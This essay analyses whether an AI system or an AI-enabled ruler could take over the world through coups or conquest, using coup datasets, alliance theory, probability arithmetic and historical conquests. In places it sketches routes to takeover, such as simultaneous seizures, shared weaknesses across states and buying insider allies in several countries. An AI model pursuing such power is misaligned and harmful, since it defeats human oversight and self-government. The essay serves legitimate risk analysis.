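Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), contrasted states with politicians competing to lead a party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others usually back that candidate, because they can share in the victory and losing the contest doesn't endanger them. Officers in a coup behave in a similar way. But Waltz argued that states under anarchy, if free to choose, tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Scholars of international relations call this balancing.

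A plotter can win a coup by making everyone think that he is unstoppable. If Waltz is right, a state that seemed about to become unstoppable would instead give all the others a reason to combine against it while they still could.

Power alone may not be enough to unite other states against one, since the United States has been the strongest state for decades and most others have not united against it. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's power, how near it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to intend. A ruler who had just staged an AI-enabled coup would look threatening by most of these measures. Walt also thought that weak states with no useful allies nearby were more likely to give in.

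Randall Schweller raised a different objection in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), that Waltz and Walt paid too much attention to states that want to keep what they have. Other states want more, and they may join the stronger side to share the spoils or because they expect it to prevail. Of these theories, this one comes closest to describing a coup between states, and it explains how a taker might keep a coalition from forming.

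For that to work, the states that join have to believe that the winner will reward them. A general can credibly promise a colonel the ministry of defence, because he will need somebody to run it. An AI system that would soon need no human allies might find it harder to make such a promise believable, though greedy or frightened governments might not think about it long enough to doubt it.

Balancing also takes time, because governments have to notice the danger, agree about it, and build or move weapons. They would have many chances to do this during a takeover that took years, but little chance during one that took a weekend. Luttwak's advice about speed applies here too, except that someone trying to take over the world would have to keep forces on several continents from assembling. Finding out how often states have balanced in time requires looking at the history of conquest.

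Conquering other states also means fighting far from home, whereas coup plotters are usually already in the capital or can drive there. Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), described a "loss of strength gradient", the rate at which a state weakens as it fights further from home. Suppose one state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 8 for every thousand kilometres, while another has a strength of 40 on its own ground. The stronger state can win there only if the weaker one is less than 7,500 kilometres away.

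Better transport makes the gradient less steep, and for some purposes it may already be flat. A copy of an AI system is as capable on a computer in Brazil as on one in California, and distance doesn't weaken a cyber attack. But drones, their fuel and their spare parts still have to travel, unless the attacker can seize them or have them made where they are needed. Boulding's gradient is therefore a weaker obstacle to an AI than to an army, but it is probably still an obstacle.

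In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that a great power can dominate its own region but that it is practically impossible for one to dominate the world, because it is so difficult to land an army on a distant coast that another great power defends. He allowed one exception, a state that achieved clear nuclear superiority over its rivals. That exception is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage, so someone who expects AI to provide one can accept Mearsheimer's theory and still think that world domination is possible.

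### Could the world acquire a centre?

All of this assumes that the world will continue to have no central command, but Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) argues that a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence is bound to appear eventually. In his account, people and groups struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as having a standing of their own, and no arrangement that denies it to some of them is stable. Anarchy also makes weapons and wars more and more destructive, which makes living without a common authority harder to bear and pushes this struggle towards a world state.

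Wendt allows that the process might stall for long periods, and he doesn't try to establish when it will end. Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, doubts that it must lead to any particular outcome. Wendt is the best-known constructivist in international relations, and constructivists hold that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon objects that a fixed outcome leaves people too little freedom to make something else of it. If he is right, a world state is possible but not inevitable.

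Wendt's theory gives only limited support to the argument from coups, because it describes how states might come to accept a common authority rather than how a few people could impose one. If recognition drives the process, a world ruled by conquest ought to be unstable, because most people would lack recognition. The theory is also about what human beings will put up with, and a ruler with loyal machines might not need to care about that.

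If he were right, though, it would matter a great deal, because a genuine world state would have the single hierarchy and the capital city that a coup requires. Plotters inside it could then try to take the whole world as soldiers have taken Ghana. People who favour a world government as protection against dangerous technology would have to consider this risk. No such government exists now, and even fairly modest attempts to centralise force, such as the merger in South Korea, have occurred within states.

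### The arithmetic of several seizures

Without a centre to capture, a taker who wants to use coups has to carry out more than one. With the same even chance in each state as in the earlier example of the nine nuclear powers, the odds of taking all of them fall quickly as the number of states grows, unless one cause decides every outcome:

| States that must fall | All outcomes independent | One shared cause decides all |
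|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 50% |

Even if plotters had a 90% chance of seizing each of nine states, and the attempts were independent, they would have only a 39% chance of taking all nine. They would need about a 93% chance in each state to have an even chance of taking them all.

Even the figure of one half may be too high. Francesco Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that real coups succeed about half the time because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of hanging. If so, the rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. Someone who had to strike in nine capitals on the same day couldn't wait for the best moment in each.

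The disagreement about independence matters more than any of this. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some shared cause, such as a flaw in AI systems that all nine states use, would decide every outcome together, and that otherwise the outcomes are independent. The chance of taking all nine rises from 0.2% to about 5%, and nearly all of that 5% comes from the case with the shared cause. The parallel version of the argument therefore depends mainly on whether such a cause could exist, and much less on whether each separate coup has a 40% or a 60% chance.

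A link between the outcomes can also work against the plotters. If one government uncovers the plot and warns the others, a failure in one place becomes a failure everywhere. Plotters who seize countries one at a time face a slower version of this problem, because each seizure puts the remaining states on guard. If their chances are 50% in the first state, 30% in the second and 20% in the third, they take all three only 3% of the time. But if each conquest gives them more resources and their chances rise from 50% to 70% to 90%, they take all three about 32% of the time. Theories of balancing and bandwagoning are in effect about which of these sequences to expect.

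Nigeria in 1966 shows the difficulty on a small scale. Power lay partly with the federal government and partly with Ahmadu Bello, who ruled the Northern Region, so a group of young officers had to attack both. They killed Bello and the federal prime minister, but Luttwak thinks that having two targets overextended them. The army's senior officer, General Ironsi, staged a counter-coup and took power instead.

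The other disputed number is how many states must fall. If the taker needs only any five of the nine nuclear powers, and each attempt independently has even odds, the chance is back up to 50%. The chance of taking at least seven is about 9%. Both figures are much higher than the chance of taking all nine, but two to four nuclear powers would remain outside the taker's control and alarmed. Whether that counts as success depends on what the captured states could do to the rest by force. One seizure might be enough if the first state had a large enough lead in technology, but the taker would need all nine if a single surviving nuclear power could do enough damage to make conquest not worth attempting.

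## What the record of coups shows

The calculation for several seizures used an even chance of success for each attempt, which is close to the actual rate for coups. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That rate may not apply to taking much more than one country, because it comes from a particular group of states and from plotters who could choose when to strike.

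### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier datasets to build their own, which left 1,259 alleged coups to check. Only about 450 met their definition. Of the rest, 171 left no trace in the sources they searched, 167 were plots or rumours that never became an open challenge, and 153 were attacks by rebels with no allies inside the government. They leave plots out partly because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse to arrest opponents.

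Later versions of the data give almost the same success rate. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024) used a version that ran to 2023 and contained 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. The totals may soon change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that updates in the following weeks would lead to substantial revisions.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts more kinds of event. It includes attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, not only the chief executive, and conspiracies that governments stopped before anyone acted.

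| Dataset | Period | Events | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original paper | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 (50%) |
| Same project, as used by Qi | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 (50%) |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 (54%) |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 (41%) |

The success rate of coups falls by 13 percentage points if we count the plots that governments caught early. It would presumably fall further if we could also count the ones that the plotters abandoned.

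A third dataset, Colpus, records who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced it in *Varieties of Coups D'état* because no other global dataset had this information. These details matter for the argument about AI because a general who ousts another general in the same junta changes much less than officers who overthrow a whole system of government.

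The rank of the plotters matters too. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. A general brings his reputation, his contacts and usually some troops who are used to obeying him, so counting the people who storm the palace understates what the plotters started with. Jerry Rawlings, who led the ten soldiers in Ghana, was only a flight lieutenant, but he had already ruled the country for a few months in 1979.

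### Where coups happen

Between 1950 and 2010, 94 states had at least one coup attempt, so roughly half of the world's states had none. Powell and Thyne counted 169 attempts in Africa, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East and 59 in Asia. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded.

Some countries have had many coup attempts. Qi lists 23 in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 17 in Sudan, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Qi records 13 attempts and no successes in Venezuela, although many histories would count the fall of its dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez in January 1958 as a coup. Even with these countries included, coups are rare. Counting each country once for every year since 1950 gives over 12,000 country-years, and the number of attempts is about 4% of that.

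Coups are much more common under some types of government than others. In Qi's figures, regimes run by a group of officers make up 5.6% of country-years but have over 22% of the coups, about four times their share. Regimes built around one leader make up 13% of country-years and have 23% of the coups. Regimes run by a dominant party, such as China's, make up 22.6% of country-years but have only 16.7% of the coups.

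This weakens the two-step version of the argument, because the countries most likely to lead in AI are a long-established democracy and a dominant-party state, and the record suggests that both would be hard to seize in an ordinary coup. But an AI-enabled coup would not need the soldiers whose loyalty has protected democracies so far, and we can't estimate from any dataset how safe a democracy would be without that protection.

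Coups in nuclear-armed states are rarer still. In April 1961, a year after France's first nuclear test, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio and television, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within a week without reaching Paris. The Soviet coup of 1991 also failed. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* (2016) mentions only one other attempt in Eastern Europe since 1950, the Ukrainian revolution of 2014, which arguably was not a coup.

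Pakistan is the clear case of a successful coup in a nuclear-armed state. In October 1999, about 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests, the army overthrew the prime minister within hours and its chief, Pervez Musharraf, took power. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the coup, because the army already controlled them. A nuclear power can therefore be seized from the inside, but Pakistan had a long history of military rule before it had the bomb, so its case is weak evidence about the United States or China. The coup also gave Musharraf no control over the nuclear weapons of India, which he had fought in Kashmir that summer.

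### Plotters choose their moment

Capozza proposed that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk, and Qi states the condition exactly. Suppose success is worth B to the plotters, failure means a loss of C, and the probability of success is p. They should attempt the coup if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed C/(B + C). This threshold is one half if failure is as bad as success is good, and three quarters if failure is three times as bad.

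Qi takes the 50% success rate as a rough sign that plotters wait for even odds. This doesn't quite follow, because if plotters never acted on worse than even odds and sometimes acted on better ones, more than half of all attempts would succeed. Presumably some plotters overestimate their chances. Others, as Qi points out, can't wait. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 when the president was trying to remove him from his command.

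Plotters can raise the success rate of coups a great deal by acting only when their chances are good. Suppose that a coup this year would have a 50% chance of success in each of four states and a 5% chance in each of 96 others. If plotters act only in the four, about two coups succeed, and the dataset shows a success rate of about 50%. If they acted in all 100 states, about seven would succeed.

Someone trying to take over the world would need to seize particular states, however difficult, including some where nobody has thought a coup worth trying for a century. If his chance in each of the nine nuclear powers were 5% and the outcomes were independent, his chance of taking all nine would be 1 in 512 billion. If his chance in each were 50%, it would be 1 in 512.

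Besides dividing their armed forces, rulers can protect themselves by giving the army more money. According to *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, this should make soldiers less willing to rebel but more capable of doing so. Either measure may prevent coups without lowering the success rate. If rival guard units deter all the weaker plots, the few that go ahead may still succeed half the time. The success rates in Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Middle East all lie between 46% and 56%, although the number of attempts varies widely.

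An AI system might be more patient than a colonel who fears imminent arrest, and could wait years for a good moment to seize a state. But seizing several states at once requires good moments in all of them to coincide. If such moments occur in 4% of years in each of two states, independently, they occur in both in the same year about once in 600 years. The AI would have to create the opportunities itself or find a common weakness that provides them everywhere at once.

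### Do coups spread from one country to another?

If each coup made the next one easier, someone trying to subdue humanity might only have to start the process. Coups seem to come in waves. Qi's table lists 16 attempts in 1963 and 18 in 1966, and Powell and Thyne count 12 successes in each of those years, the most on record. The number of coups then fell for decades. A new wave began in 2020, mostly in French-speaking Africa. The website Noon Post counts at least ten successful coups and seven failed attempts in this wave.

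A wave of coups can have several causes. Neighbouring countries may share weaknesses, such as poverty and a badly paid army. A single event, for example a fall in the price of their main export, may hit them all at once. Or officers in one country may be copying officers in another, and only then are the coups contagious.

In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) tried to separate these causes, which they argued earlier studies' methods couldn't do. They used extreme bounds analysis, which estimates the same effect many times with different control variables and assumptions, such as how long a coup takes to influence other countries or whether it spreads between trading partners. An effect that appears under only a few of these choices is probably not real. They ran nearly 1.2 million models and found clear evidence against contagion among coups, although events with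 mass participation did spread across borders.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a crowd that sees another crowd bring down a government learns that crowds can do it, while a colonel who hears about a coup in a neighboring country still doesn't know what the other officers in his own army will do. According to the coordination theory, that is what he most needs to know.

The study came out before the recent wave of African coups, which might be different. But that wave has an obvious common cause, at least in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Jihadist insurgents have been killing soldiers in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger for years, and the officers who seized power in all three blamed the previous government for failing to stop them. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), describes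 how the same wars now threaten the juntas. Junior officers and frontline soldiers bear the losses but have little say in how their rulers fight the war. In early 2025, soldiers at one remote garrison in Niger mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Some officers may well have imitated coups in neighboring countries too, but an insurgency that spans three countries could produce coups in all of them without imitation.

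Even if a coup in one country did set off coups in others, the leader of the first would not gain control of the other countries. The successful coups of 1966 put unconnected officers in power, each in charge of his own country. In the Sahel, the three juntas have formed an alliance and left the regional bloc ECOWAS together, but each still has its own ruler and army, and none takes orders from another.

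### When plotters take only part of a country

Taking the government doesn't always mean controlling the country, as the Bolsheviks found after they took Petrograd in 1917.

In July 1936, Spanish generals rose against the Republic and took control of roughly half of its army. Within days they held Spanish Morocco, Seville, Zaragoza and much of the north-west. They failed in Madrid, Barcelona and Valencia, and the government kept more than half of the population and most of the industry. The rebels' best soldiers, about 30,000 men of the Army of Africa, were stuck in Morocco because sailors had overpowered their officers and kept most of the fleet for the Republic. German and Italian aircraft helped carry the soldiers to Spain. The rebels then took almost three years to conquer the rest of the country.

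In the hundred-unit model, all soldiers form the same estimate of who will win. Spanish soldiers formed different estimates because each garrison mainly looked at what was happening in its own city. In the first hours, the side that was winning in Seville was losing in Barcelona. If garrisons of one army can disagree about who is winning, 200 armies seem much less likely to all surrender together.

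The Soviet plotters of 1991 started with much more authority than the Spanish generals. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB. They formally commanded every armed body in the country, but their control barely extended beyond parts of Moscow. The mayor of Leningrad persuaded the regional commander to keep his troops out of the city. Estonia declared its independence on the second day of the coup and Latvia on the third. The Soviet Union, which the plotters had tried to hold together, ceased to exist four months later.

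Myanmar's senior officers, by contrast, stayed united. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested the country's elected leaders and took over the government in a morning. But strikes and protests followed, then armed resistance, and ethnic armies that had held parts of the borderlands for decades joined in. A study for the BBC World Service in late 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory. Its opponents held 42%, and the two sides were fighting over the rest. The army has since regained some ground, including the northern town of Lashio, which rebels gave up under pressure from China.

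In October 2021 Sudan's generals seized power with two separate forces, the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that the former dictator Omar al-Bashir had built up partly as protection against the army. In April 2023 the two went to war. The paramilitaries took most of Khartoum, and the army's government moved to Port Sudan, on the Red Sea. The army recaptured the capital in the spring of 2025, but that October the paramilitaries took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. The two forces had seized the state together in a day, but after two and a half years of war neither had subdued the other. Dividing a country's forces to prevent coups had worked roughly as it should in theory, since nobody could capture them all, but the Sudanese suffered terribly.

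The attempt in Niger in August 2026 ended much faster. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that state media called the attackers "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". Reuters' sources, cited in the Russian magazine Profile's *В Нигере подавили мятеж военнослужащих на авиабазе в Ниамее* (2026), said the soldiers came from towns in the south-west where units had been suffering heavy losses. By the morning of 29 August, the mutineers held the state television station, the government still held the presidential palace, and the two sides were fighting over the area around the airport. By evening, loyal troops had recaptured the airbase from the mutineers. Hundreds of soldiers failed in Niger, whereas ten had succeeded in Ghana, so we can predict very little about who will win from numbers alone.

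Most of these plotters began inside a state, with rank, barracks and an existing chain of command. They still faced armed people who didn't accept the coup. Someone trying to subdue all of humanity would face such people in every other country, and they would already have governments, budgets and air forces.

### How other states respond

Foreign governments sometimes reverse a seizure of power. In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would not cover this, because he was the sitting executive, but he was trying to hold a state illegally. The West African bloc ECOWAS sent several thousand troops, mostly from Senegal, which surrounds The Gambia except at the coast. The Gambian army didn't resist, and Jammeh flew into exile in January 2017.

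ECOWAS tried to repeat this in July 2023, when the commander of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took the president prisoner. The bloc imposed sanctions and gave Tchiani a week to restore the president or face a possible invasion. He ignored the deadline. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves, and ECOWAS backed down, although Nigeria alone has about eight times Niger's population. By February 2024 it had lifted most of the sanctions.

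In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon was still free and in command of most of his army, and he asked for help. Nigeria sent fighter jets and then troops, France gave support, and the coup failed within the day. Foreign help also made a difference in Niger in 2026, where it went to Tchiani's junta. Mutineers attacked the airbase where the Africa Corps, a Russian force, has its headquarters, and the junta asked the Russians to help put them down. allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026) reports that the Russians used drones and took part in the fighting. allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports that Russia confirmed it had helped and that the alliance of the three Sahel juntas condemned the attempt.

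In these cases, foreign forces were most effective when someone with a claim to be the lawful government could invite them in, and when the country was small or the outcome was still undecided. They held back from Niger in 2023, once the plotters had the support of the whole army and of allies willing to fight. The cases partly support both balancing and bandwagoning. Nigeria's action against plotters in Benin fits balancing, while Mali and Burkina Faso's support for Niger's coup leader just after he had won fits bandwagoning.

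A coup in a great power would probably not provoke an invasion. Nobody tried to reverse Musharraf's coup by force, and nobody would lightly invade the United States to restore its constitution. Foreign armies would therefore probably not interrupt the first step of the two-step version. The same can't be assumed of the second step, because the foreign governments in these cases were reacting to what a ruler had done to his own country; Tchiani, for example, had not threatened to conquer Nigeria.

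### Removing a leader from outside

Manuals for plotters recommend capturing the leader, and some evidence supports this advice. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent. Part of this link may exist because plotters who are already winning can more easily catch a president, but capture also prevents the leader from contradicting them on the radio. The findings also suggest that a separate presidential guard makes capture less likely.

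Foreign governments often have some part in coups, although it is hard to say in how many. The Cline Center records whether foreign governments were involved in each coup, but not which governments, and it has denied press reports that it had documented more than 300 cases of American involvement.

In January 2026 the United States came close to a pure test of whether capturing a ruler gives control of his state. Its forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York to stand trial. When Tchiani's soldiers seized their president in Niger in 2023, the army accepted a new ruler of their choosing within two days. In Venezuela, the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. The soldiers and police who had obeyed Maduro now obeyed her, and his ministers of defence and the interior at first kept their posts.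 President Trump said that the United States would run the country, but he had no one in its ministries to help him do so.

The raid therefore counts against the idea that capturing a leader gives control of the state apparatus. A chain of command is designed to survive the loss of the person at the top, and the next in line was a Venezuelan whom the officials already knew.

But Washington did win concessions over oil from Rodríguez's government, soon after Trump threatened her with a worse fate than Maduro's if she refused to cooperate. An outsider may be able to get part of what it wants from a government it doesn't control by threatening that government's leader. An outsider with a large enough military lead could perhaps rule many countries this way, without staging a coup in any of them. It would have to be able to hurt each government badly while that government could do little in return.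 The United States had that advantage over Venezuela but would not have it over Russia. Ruling this way depends on having the stronger force, so it doesn't show that a small force can beat a larger one.

### Reaching for a second state

None of the plotters in these datasets tried to seize several states at once, so we can't use their success rate to estimate how often such an attempt would work. The closest cases are a few rulers and parties that had people inside more than one state.

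In February 1963, officers linked to the Ba'ath party, which wanted to unite the Arabs in a single state, seized power in Iraq. A month later, Ba'athist officers seized Syria. If a shared organisation could bring two seized states under one government, it should have done so here. The two governments announced a union with Egypt in April, but it never took effect. The Iraqi Ba'athists lost power that November, and by the time they regained it in 1968, the party had split into hostile Iraqi and Syrian branches. In the 1980s Syria sided with Iran against Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. By then each branch had its own country and army, and neither wanted to give them up to the other. Copies of one AI system might be more loyal to each other than the Ba'athists were.

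The officers who ruled Greece failed more quickly. They had taken power in a coup in 1967, and Greek officers also already commanded the National Guard of Cyprus, an independent state. In July 1974 the junta used them to overthrow the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. The coup succeeded at first, but Turkey invaded Cyprus five days later. The junta ordered a general mobilisation, which was chaotic, and within days it had handed power back to civilians. Here a neighbour did act in time to oppose the expansion, and the junta's attempt to take Cyprus led to its fall in Greece.

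Stalin had more success. In the years after 1945, communists who took direction from Moscow gained control of the police, and then of the whole government, in Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. This comes closer than any coup to the parallel version of the argument, since one centre used loyal people inside several states to gain control of them all. But the force behind these takeovers was large. The Red Army had occupied most of these countries, and although it had left Czechoslovakia before the communists took over there in February 1948, everyone knew it was still stationed nearby. Yugoslavia's communists had won power largely by their own fighting and had an army that answered to them. When they quarrelled with Stalin in 1948, he expelled them from his organisation of communist parties and called on Yugoslav communists to replace their leaders, but hardly any commanders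 in the Yugoslav army obeyed him.

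## What the history of conquest shows

Tito's officers would not take orders from Moscow, so Stalin could have taken Yugoslavia only by invading it. A person or an AI system trying to rule the world would face the same problem in most countries, so conquest is a closer comparison than a coup. A few conquerors have won with very small forces of their own.

### Three small expeditions

The best-known examples in debates about AI come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which uses them to argue that a takeover does not require more power than everyone else combined.

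Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés got into the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. He then had to march back to the coast, because the Spanish governor had sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He defeated that force and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520 a revolt drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city.

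Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, in an ambush and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca factions then helped Pizarro take Cuzco, the capital. The Spanish ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

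Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans with him in the Indian Ocean. The Portuguese planned to seize the ports through which much of the world's trade passed. His enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly. It can do this with a tiny share of the world's resources and little knowledge of the place it is invading, even while its own leaders are fighting each other. It needs better technology and more cunning than its opponents, but not much more. He doubts the equipment was enough by itself. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all of it and trained them to use it. He guesses the conquerors' other advantage was experience, since Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow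 and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century.

Afonso's case is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo dates the completion of the plan to 1513, but Afonso's attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he did not get firm control of Hormuz until 1515. He captured ports but never conquered an empire. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese lasted in Asia partly because they deferred to the great land powers, whose rulers cared little about the sea. Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. A small AI might similarly seize something valuable that stronger powers had left poorly guarded, but it would still face those powers afterwards.

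The conquistadors had quite a lot of failures, although Kokotajlo also says that they did not have many to set against their few successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico City. Hernando de Soto's failure is more interesting because he had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa. In 1539 he landed in Florida with some 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had taken to Peru, and used the same method of seizing chiefs as hostages. He died on the Mississippi three years later, and about half of his men got out alive, having conquered nothing. De Soto had the technology and the experience, but there was no empire for him to capture.

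### Who did the fighting

If Kokotajlo's figures for the final siege of Tenochtitlan are right, Spaniards made up about 1% or less of their own side. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall includes among the myths the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Americas alone. Spanish expeditions routinely looked for local allies. Cortés brought 200 native Cubans to Mexico. Pedro de Alvarado marched into Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahua warriors from central Mexico, expecting to find rival groups he could turn against each other, and he found them. When Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first and more than 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Restall thinks that without these allies, the siege would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces.

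Kokotajlo would agree with much of this, since he attributes the conquests largely to diplomacy. The army that took Tenochtitlan was about as large as the army defending it. A small group of foreigners had joined a large local coalition and took control of it at the end, when they broke their treaties with their allies. That is a frightening precedent, but it doesn't show that a small force can beat a large one.

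The Spanish conquest of Mexico also shows that balancing can help a conqueror. The city of Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, and a few hundred Spaniards must have looked much less dangerous than Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans joined the weaker side against the strongest power they knew, which is consistent with Waltz's theory. They ended up under Spanish rule, though with a favoured status. An AI system with few resources of its own might benefit in the same way if, for example, the United States and China each accepted its help against the other.

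Someone who had just captured a superpower could not take this route, because nobody would mistake him for the lesser danger. So the conquest of Mexico supports the scenario in which AI advisers slowly come to rule the people they advise, but it gives very little support to the two-step version of the argument from coups.

### The objection from disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases. In Barnett's reading of the historians, these diseases had wrecked American societies before the conquerors beat them, and technology and strategy contributed relatively little to the conquest.

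Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, whose opponents had the same diseases as the Portuguese. He added that even if disease cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, the conquerors were so outnumbered that it would hardly matter. A force that takes over a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease has still taken over one with 1,000 times its strength. Barnett didn't accept this arithmetic, because he thinks a civilisation that loses nine tenths of its people can no longer coordinate at all, which would leave it with much less than a tenth of its strength.

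Disease only partly explains the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, when Cortés had already held Moctezuma for months, so it can't explain how he got into Tenochtitlan. It did kill the next emperor and much of the city's population before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an emperor and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived was over the succession. But the often-quoted 90% population decline took most of a century, so neither Cortés nor Pizarro fought a society that had already lost that share of its people. Restall names disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons as the main causes of the Spanish victories, and he thinks an expedition would very likely have failed if any one of them had been missing.

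Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests, but it seems right for Peru, at least. Afonso's case is the only one of his three without an epidemic, and also the only one in which no empire fell.

How much this matters for AI is unclear. Someone who thinks disease was essential could argue that modern states are not weakened in that way. But others worry that an AI takeover might happen during a pandemic or a great war, or that a hostile AI might start one.

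### Rulers whose orders people obeyed

De Soto's failure suggests another explanation, that the big empires fell quickly because they were centralised. An invader who captured the ruler could govern through the existing hierarchy, much as coup plotters do. This wasn't possible among peoples who had no such hierarchy.

Peru is the best example of conquerors ruling through a state they had seized. The Inca emperor Atahualpa went on issuing orders after the Spanish captured him. He had gold and silver brought from all over the empire for his ransom, and his generals held off attacking for fear of what would happen to him. After his death the Spanish kept much of the Inca system, including the local lords and the labour draft, and used the draft to send workers to their silver mines.

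The Mapuche of southern Chile had no king and no capital. The Inca had failed to conquer them, and the Spanish, who founded Santiago in 1541, had little more success. The Mapuche killed one Spanish governor in 1553 and another in 1598, and then forced the Spanish out of all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River. By then the Mapuche had learned to fight on horseback. Most of their land stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it between 1861 and 1883, more than three centuries after Pizarro took Cuzco. The last kingdom of the Maya, who lived under many small rulers, did not fall until 1697.

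Mexico fits this pattern less well. Moctezuma's subjects obeyed him in captivity for about half a year, then stopped and chose his brother as emperor, much as Venezuelan officials turned to Maduro's vice-president. The Aztec empire was also fairly loose. Its subject cities paid tribute but kept their own rulers, so they could change sides once the capital looked weak. Tenochtitlan's unpopularity mattered more to the outcome than its hierarchy. Some decentralised peoples fell fast. The Taíno of Hispaniola lived under several chiefs, and Spain subdued the island in little more than a decade. Southern Chile was also poor and remote, so the Spanish had less reason to persist there than in Peru.

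If the pattern holds even roughly, it makes humanity today harder to subdue in one way and easier in another. The world as a whole, like the Mapuche, has no single ruler to capture. But nearly everybody now lives under a state, and most of these states reach much further into people's lives than the Inca state did. Each of the world's roughly 200 states could be very useful to whoever captured its hierarchy, but capturing one would not give control of the others, just as holding Atahualpa captive gave the Spanish no control over the Aztecs.

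### Buying a commander

An outsider can sometimes take control of a hierarchy by making a deal with an insider. In June 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, fought the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and the ruler had perhaps 50,000. But Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the Bengali army and wanted the throne, and Mir Jafar's troops stayed out of the battle. Clive won and lost only about two dozen men. Mir Jafar then paid the Company some £2.5 million and Clive himself £234,000.

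Plassey was close to a foreign-sponsored coup, and is probably a better precedent for AI takeover than the cases in Ghana or Dahomey. Clive did not need a post in Bengal because his ally Mir Jafar had one. An AI system with money and good information about people's ambitions might look for a similar ally in each of several countries.

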